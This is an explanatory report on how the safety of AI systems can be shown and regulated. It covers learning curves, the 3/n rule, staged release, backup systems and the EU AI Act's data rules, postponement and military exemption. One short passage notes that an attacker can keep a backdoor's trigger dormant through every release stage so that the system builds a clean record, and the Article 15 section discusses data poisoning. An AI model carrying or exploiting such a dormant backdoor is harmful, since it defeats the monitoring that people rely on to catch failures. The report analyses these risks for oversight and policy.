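Engineers can estimate the number of images they need from a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves with more data. Suppose the model misses 4% of pedestrians after training on 10,000 images and 2% after 40,000. If errors keep halving each time the data quadruples, reaching 1% will take 160,000 images, and reaching 0.5% will take 640,000. Adding a radar may be cheaper than collecting the last 480,000 images. The committee accepts this kind of trade-off between collecting more data and using other parts of the car to handle the model's errors.

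The label requirement needs a separate test. To support the 0.1% figure under the 3/*n* rule, someone would have to recheck about 3,000 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes. The limit on label errors has to be well below the model's target error rate, because if 1% of the test labels were wrong, even a perfect model would appear to be wrong 1% of the time.

The entry for people pushing bicycles reflects a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an autonomous Uber car killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road at night. The car's software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, which delayed the braking.

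A requirement like this still depends on someone thinking of the right scenarios. The committee suggests having several teams write requirements independently and then compare them. For the customs camera, one team might have listed letters and digits that look alike.

### The case for staged use

If a system can collect enough evidence of its safety only by operating, demanding full proof first would keep it out of use forever. Keeping it out does harm when the people it would replace also make mistakes. Supporters of staged release propose starting where a failure would do little harm, monitoring the system closely, and expanding its use as its record of safe operation grows. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a formal version called confidence bootstrapping, in which safe operation so far determines how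 much further operation is justified.

The 3/*n* rule gives a rough idea of how this could work:

expected failures in the next stage ≤ 3 × new uses ÷ clean uses so far

After 3,000 uses without a failure, the expected number of failures in the next 300 is at most 0.3, with 95% confidence. If each stage adds 10% to the total and no failure occurs, the system reaches 30,000 uses after 25 stages. This is slow, but no stage requires accepting a large risk.

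Backup systems can make it faster to show that an AI system is safe. The textbook chapter *Safety* advises engineers to treat learned models as unreliable components and build a safe system around them. A self-driving car, for example, might have a simple backup brake that uses radar to stop the car for any solid object ahead. Engineers can check such a brake by conventional methods, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) argues that this gives them a stronger starting point than road testing alone.

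The benefit of a backup system depends on it failing at different times from the main system. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000 independently, both miss the same one only once in a million. If the radar instead misses 10% of the obstacles that the camera misses, both miss one in 10,000, a hundred times as often. Two models trained on the same mislabelled files could fail together even more often.

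The National Academies committee accepts much of this argument. It wants continuous monitoring after release and an independent body that receives reports of crashes and near misses. But it also wants manufacturers to show that a system is safe enough before *broad* use, instead of investigating after accidents. It suggests reviewing deployment plans in advance, much as ethics boards review research on people. Staged release is compatible with this if the early stages are small and someone outside the company can stop the next stage.

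The argument is strongest for systems whose failures show up quickly. A car's prediction of where a pedestrian will walk can be checked within seconds, but errors by police and intelligence systems may never be discovered. If people notice only one failure in ten, a record of *n* uses without a known failure supports an upper bound on the failure rate of 30/*n* instead of 3/*n*, so 30,000 such uses show only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If nobody checks for failures, the record can't provide any bound.

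Evidence from one setting also counts for less in another. In an example from *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), 200 clean scenarios in a new setting gave 84.4% confidence in a self-driving system. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old setting raised this to only about 89.9%, even though the new setting had fewer adverse conditions. A military system that moves from peacetime exercises to war faces more adverse conditions instead.

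An attacker can also hold back a backdoor's trigger until the system is widely used. If the backdoor stays inactive through all 25 stages, the system will have an excellent safety record by then.

For these reasons, staged release can justify deploying a self-driving taxi or a hospital tool whose errors doctors can see and correct, but it is a weak justification for using AI to choose military targets. A targeting system could start by sorting old records for review, which would hurt nobody. Success at that would not show that the records were right, and the first failure in a later stage could be a strike on another school.

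## The EU AI Act's data rules and the uses they exempt

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, legally requires developers of certain AI systems to handle data carefully, but it sets no limit on the share of wrong labels. The Act covers many systems used in policing, border control, hospitals and infrastructure. It exempts purely military systems, so a European army could use a platform like Maven without meeting any of the Act's data rules.

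Most of the duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops a system and puts it on the market or into use. They apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mainly by how they are used. The first of these duties will apply in December 2027, after a postponement in 2026.

### What Article 10 requires

Article 10 covers training data, test data and validation data, which developers use to adjust a model and compare versions of it. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text. Providers must choose a suitable design for their data and deal with these matters:

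- Origin: where the data came from, how someone collected it and, for personal data, why they originally collected it.
- Preparation: how staff labelled, cleaned, updated and combined the data.
- Assumptions: what the data is supposed to measure.
- Supply: whether enough suitable data is available.
- Bias: whether the data could endanger people, harm their rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and what the provider will do about it.
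- Gaps: what is missing or too weak to meet the Act's requirements, and how to fix it.

The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. The hypothetical customs service, whose cameras were all on the southern road, would have to address its lack of data on northern traffic before using its model in the north.

Article 10 does not cover the data a system takes in during operation. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must ensure that any input it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative, but the input need not be correct. A list of buildings that still showed a school as a barracks could meet this requirement. EU data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, but a building's record is usually not personal data.

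### From "free of errors" to "the best extent possible"

The European Commission's 2021 proposal was stricter, requiring datasets to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" (quoted in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, 2023). *Compliance Challenges in Forensic Image Analysis Under the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) read this as requiring all the data behind a tool for analysing crime images to be free of error. But *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) pointed out that datasets had to meet these standards only "sufficiently" and in view of the system's purpose. That qualification was in the preamble, which helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties of its own.

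Lawmakers then added a qualification to the article itself. In the final text, published by the Council of the EU, datasets must still be relevant and sufficiently representative, but they need to be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible" for the system's purpose.

When the member states agreed their position in December 2022, they said they had made the requirements more technically feasible and less burdensome, and gave data quality as an example. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* explains why the original goals looked unrealistic. Developers rarely have a complete dataset, and even a perfect one becomes outdated. They also can't identify errors unless they know the ground truth at least approximately. The eye doctors in Guan and colleagues' study agreed with one another on barely half of their gradings, so they could not have produced labels that everyone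 accepted as free of errors.

Under the 2021 draft, a single wrong label would have been evidence of a breach. With the softer final wording, an inspector has to show that the provider could have done better, and the provider knows far more than the inspector about what was possible and what it would have cost. The final text also doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones, although *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* had called for a similar distinction. The duty to look for bias partly makes up for this omission.

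Some summaries still give the stricter rule. The European Commission's summary of Article 10 says datasets must be "free of errors", with a note that its summaries are not legally binding. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026), a study of how practitioners cope with data-quality rules, lists the article's requirement as "Datasets shall be error-free".

### Poisoning, feedback and automation bias

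Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. This includes poisoning in components that someone else trained, so a police supplier that builds on a general language model must consider backdoors the model may already contain. The article does not specify a method or how many poisoned documents a system must withstand.

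It also refers to "unauthorised third parties". The bribed customs clerk was authorised to enter reports, but he acted for a smuggler who was not, so the duty probably covers him. It is less clear whether the duty covers an employee who corrupts data on his own initiative.

If a system keeps learning after its release, the provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs will become its future inputs. Article 14 adds rules on human oversight, including one on automation bias. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) counts 12 requirements in that article and links eight of them to risks specific to AI.

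### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because the Act lists its use, or because it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device. The table combines the Act's list with examples from the European Commission's *Law Enforcement* and its page on public services.

| Field | High-risk | Outside the listed uses |
|---|---|---|
| Police | Scoring a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim; judging evidence; profiling suspects | Forecasting where burglaries will happen; reading number plates; detecting gunshots |
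| Borders | Assessing whether a traveller poses a security or health risk; helping to decide asylum claims | Verifying travel documents |
| Health | Deciding who is eligible for public healthcare; ranking emergency calls; triaging emergency patients | Finding people who may need preventive care, if nobody uses the results to decide who is eligible or comes first |
| Infrastructure | Safety components for traffic, water, gas, heating, electricity and critical digital networks | Components used only for cybersecurity |

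Place-based crime forecasting is the most surprising exclusion. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations", which closely describes the patrol feedback loop in Ensign and colleagues' study. But software like PredPol forecasts places, so its developer would not have to follow that rule unless the software also profiled individuals.

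The hypothetical customs service might also fall outside the data rules. According to the European Commission, customs authorities that check consignments do not normally count as law enforcement, and a number plate reader concerns vehicles, not people. If the system rated drivers entering the country as security risks, the border category would probably apply. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) appeared in May, and courts could still take a different view of such borderline cases.

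### One police system, duty by duty

Suppose a company builds a system for a city's police that scores how likely someone who has reported domestic violence is to be attacked again within a year. The Commission treats such systems as high-risk. For Article 10, the developer might document the following:

| Duty | Entry in the file |
|---|---|
| Design | The model predicts attacks within a year because too few happen within a month to learn from |
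| Origin | 40,000 police reports from 2016 to 2024, which officers wrote to investigate crimes |
| Preparation and labelling | Software labels a person "attacked again" if police recorded another attack within a year, which gives 8,000 such labels |
| Assumptions | The label measures attacks that police recorded, not all attacks |
| Supply | Only 150 of the people labelled "attacked again" are men, too few to test the scores for men reliably |
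| Bias | Migrants may call the police less often, so their scores may be too low |
| Gaps | No hospital records; the developer has asked for access |
| Setting | All the data comes from the city, so the police should not use the scores in nearby villages |
| Errors | Staff reread 3,000 files and found 90 wrong labels, or 3% |

Of the 90 wrong labels, 60 came from one police station, where officers opened a new file for every attack and the software failed to connect them. Linking those files would correct this systematic error and leave about 1% of labels wrong, or 400 in the whole dataset. Finding the rest would require rereading the other 37,000 files. At ten minutes each, this would take about 6,200 hours, or a year's work for three to four people. It is unclear whether the Act's phrase "the best extent possible" includes that work. The developer could call it excessive, and an inspector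 could reply that it is a small effort for a system on which lives depend.

A much larger error may remain. Suppose a survey of victims suggests that the police hear about only half of the people who are attacked again. Then about 8,000 of the 32,000 people labelled "not attacked again" were attacked, so 20% of all the labels are false. Rereading police files would not reveal these errors. The developer might satisfy that part of Article 10 by recording its assumption honestly and still have a model that underestimates the danger to people who don't call the police.

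The developer may need sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to test for this bias. The 2026 amendment moved the permission to use such data for testing to a new Article 4a and extended it from providers of high-risk systems to providers and users of AI in general, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers and users may use the data only where strictly necessary.

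The score can also affect the model's future training data. If the police protect people with high scores, fewer of them will be attacked, and those who are not attacked will be labelled as safe in the next round of training. The model would then learn to give lower scores to people in the same danger. The developer would have to record who received protection and account for it in training.

The technical file must describe where the data came from and how staff labelled and cleaned it, and the provider must keep the file for ten years. For a police system like this one, the provider checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the system. National authorities can ask for the file, but they would need to examine the data itself to discover that the answers in it were wrong.

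### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*). The amendment took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, including police, border and infrastructure systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

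According to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible, argued that companies could not be expected to comply until standards and guidelines were ready, and denied that the EU was backing down. Many countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that lawmakers set fixed dates rather than tying them to the publication of standards, so further delays to the standards would not automatically postpone the duties again.

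Opponents object mainly to how the delay interacts with the Act's rule for existing systems. A system already on the market when the duties start to apply has to comply only if its design changes significantly. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that a hiring system launched before December 2027 might stay outside the rules indefinitely (*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, 2026). Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, said this gave companies an incentive to release their riskiest systems early.

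This objection is strong for private companies but weaker for the police. The 2024 Act required systems intended for public authorities to comply by August 2030, six years after it entered into force, even if their design never changes. An old police risk score would therefore have to comply, but it could remain in use for several more years first.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment from the other side, arguing that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment gained time without fixing this.

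The case for waiting is reasonable where a duty depends on a technical measure that nobody has agreed on. It is less convincing for basic records, because a developer can write down where its police reports came from and who labelled them without a European standard.

### Standards still in draft

The Act leaves much of the detail to harmonised standards, technical documents that the EU formally recognises. A provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), the Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

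The first standard, EN 18286, received formal recognition that month. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it covers Article 17, on quality management. That article requires written procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data, so the standard should help organisations handle data consistently. But following it creates no presumption that the data itself meets Article 10.

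In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* listed a separate standard for datasets, prEN 18284, as still in development, along with the standards for bias and cybersecurity. *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, says prEN 18284 defines ways to measure whether a dataset is representative, relevant, complete and correct. A shared way to measure errors would let two inspectors get the same error rate for the domestic violence labels, but they would still need a limit, or at least a way to set one, to decide whether 1% was acceptable.

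*CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, by the head of the drafting group (Davenport, 2025), outlined the June 2025 draft. The draft had separate sections on poisoned data and poisoned labels, both referring to the unfinished cybersecurity standard. It also covered the independence of test data, a requirement the customs service did not meet when it tested its new plate reader. Davenport asked for more contributors, especially on how organisations should manage datasets over time.

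### Why the Act exempts military and intelligence uses

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private company operates them. Lawmakers exempted these systems because the EU's founding treaty leaves national security to the member states. They also argued that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force, and that national security work has its own operational needs and national rules.

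The treaty argument for the exemption is hard to dispute, since the EU cannot give itself powers that its member states have kept. The argument from international law is weaker on data, because the laws of war limit how armed forces attack but do not set rules for labeling or documenting training examples.

The exemption depends on the use, so the Act can cover one use of a piece of software and exempt another. If a company sells the same platform to an army for targeting and to a police force for profiling suspects, it must meet the high-risk rules for the police version. Police who borrow a military system, even temporarily, must make sure it complies, but an army that buys a police system for its own operations does not have to.

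### What applies to those uses instead

The main US weapons policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. It requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so software that only prepares a target list probably falls outside it. US intelligence agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis.

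Two White House memos from April 2025 govern how federal agencies use and buy AI, but both exclude national security systems. A 2024 framework had required agencies to assess the data behind high-impact national security uses of AI. It accompanied National Security Memorandum 25, which the Trump administration has since revoked.

Procurement terms can fill some of the gap. In its defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to develop security requirements for AI suppliers, covering data poisoning among other risks. But a contract can also leave the buyer to deal with the problem, as Palantir's contracts for Maven reportedly do.

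NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. In 2023, the United States launched a political declaration on military AI, which dozens of states have endorsed. Most NATO members have also ratified Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war. The United States has not ratified it, but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires of data |
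|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Pentagon staff, with waivers possible in urgent cases | Data sources that the relevant staff can audit, through the ethical principles it adopts |
| Directive 203 | US intelligence agencies | Reports must describe the quality and credibility of their sources and data |
| April 2025 memos | Federal agencies, except for national security systems | An assessment of data quality for high-impact uses |
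| Contract terms | The parties to the contract | Whatever they agree |
| NATO principles | Nobody, legally | Steps to reduce bias in datasets |
| 2023 declaration | Nobody, legally | Data sources that defence staff can audit |
| Additional Protocol I | States that ratified it; the Red Cross considers its duty to verify targets binding on all | No mention of data, but attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target |

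Directive 203 is the rule most relevant to the false report on the Chinese cargo ship. It also requires analysts to separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. A report that followed these standards should have made clear which words came from the cargo list and which conclusion came from a chatbot.

The most relevant rule for the Minab school is the duty to verify a target, because it concerns the facts an attack relies on. The duty depends on what is feasible, and a commander with 1,000 targets to approve in a day could argue that very little checking was feasible. But the United States chose when to start the campaign and how many targets to strike on the first day, so it controlled how much time it had to check them.
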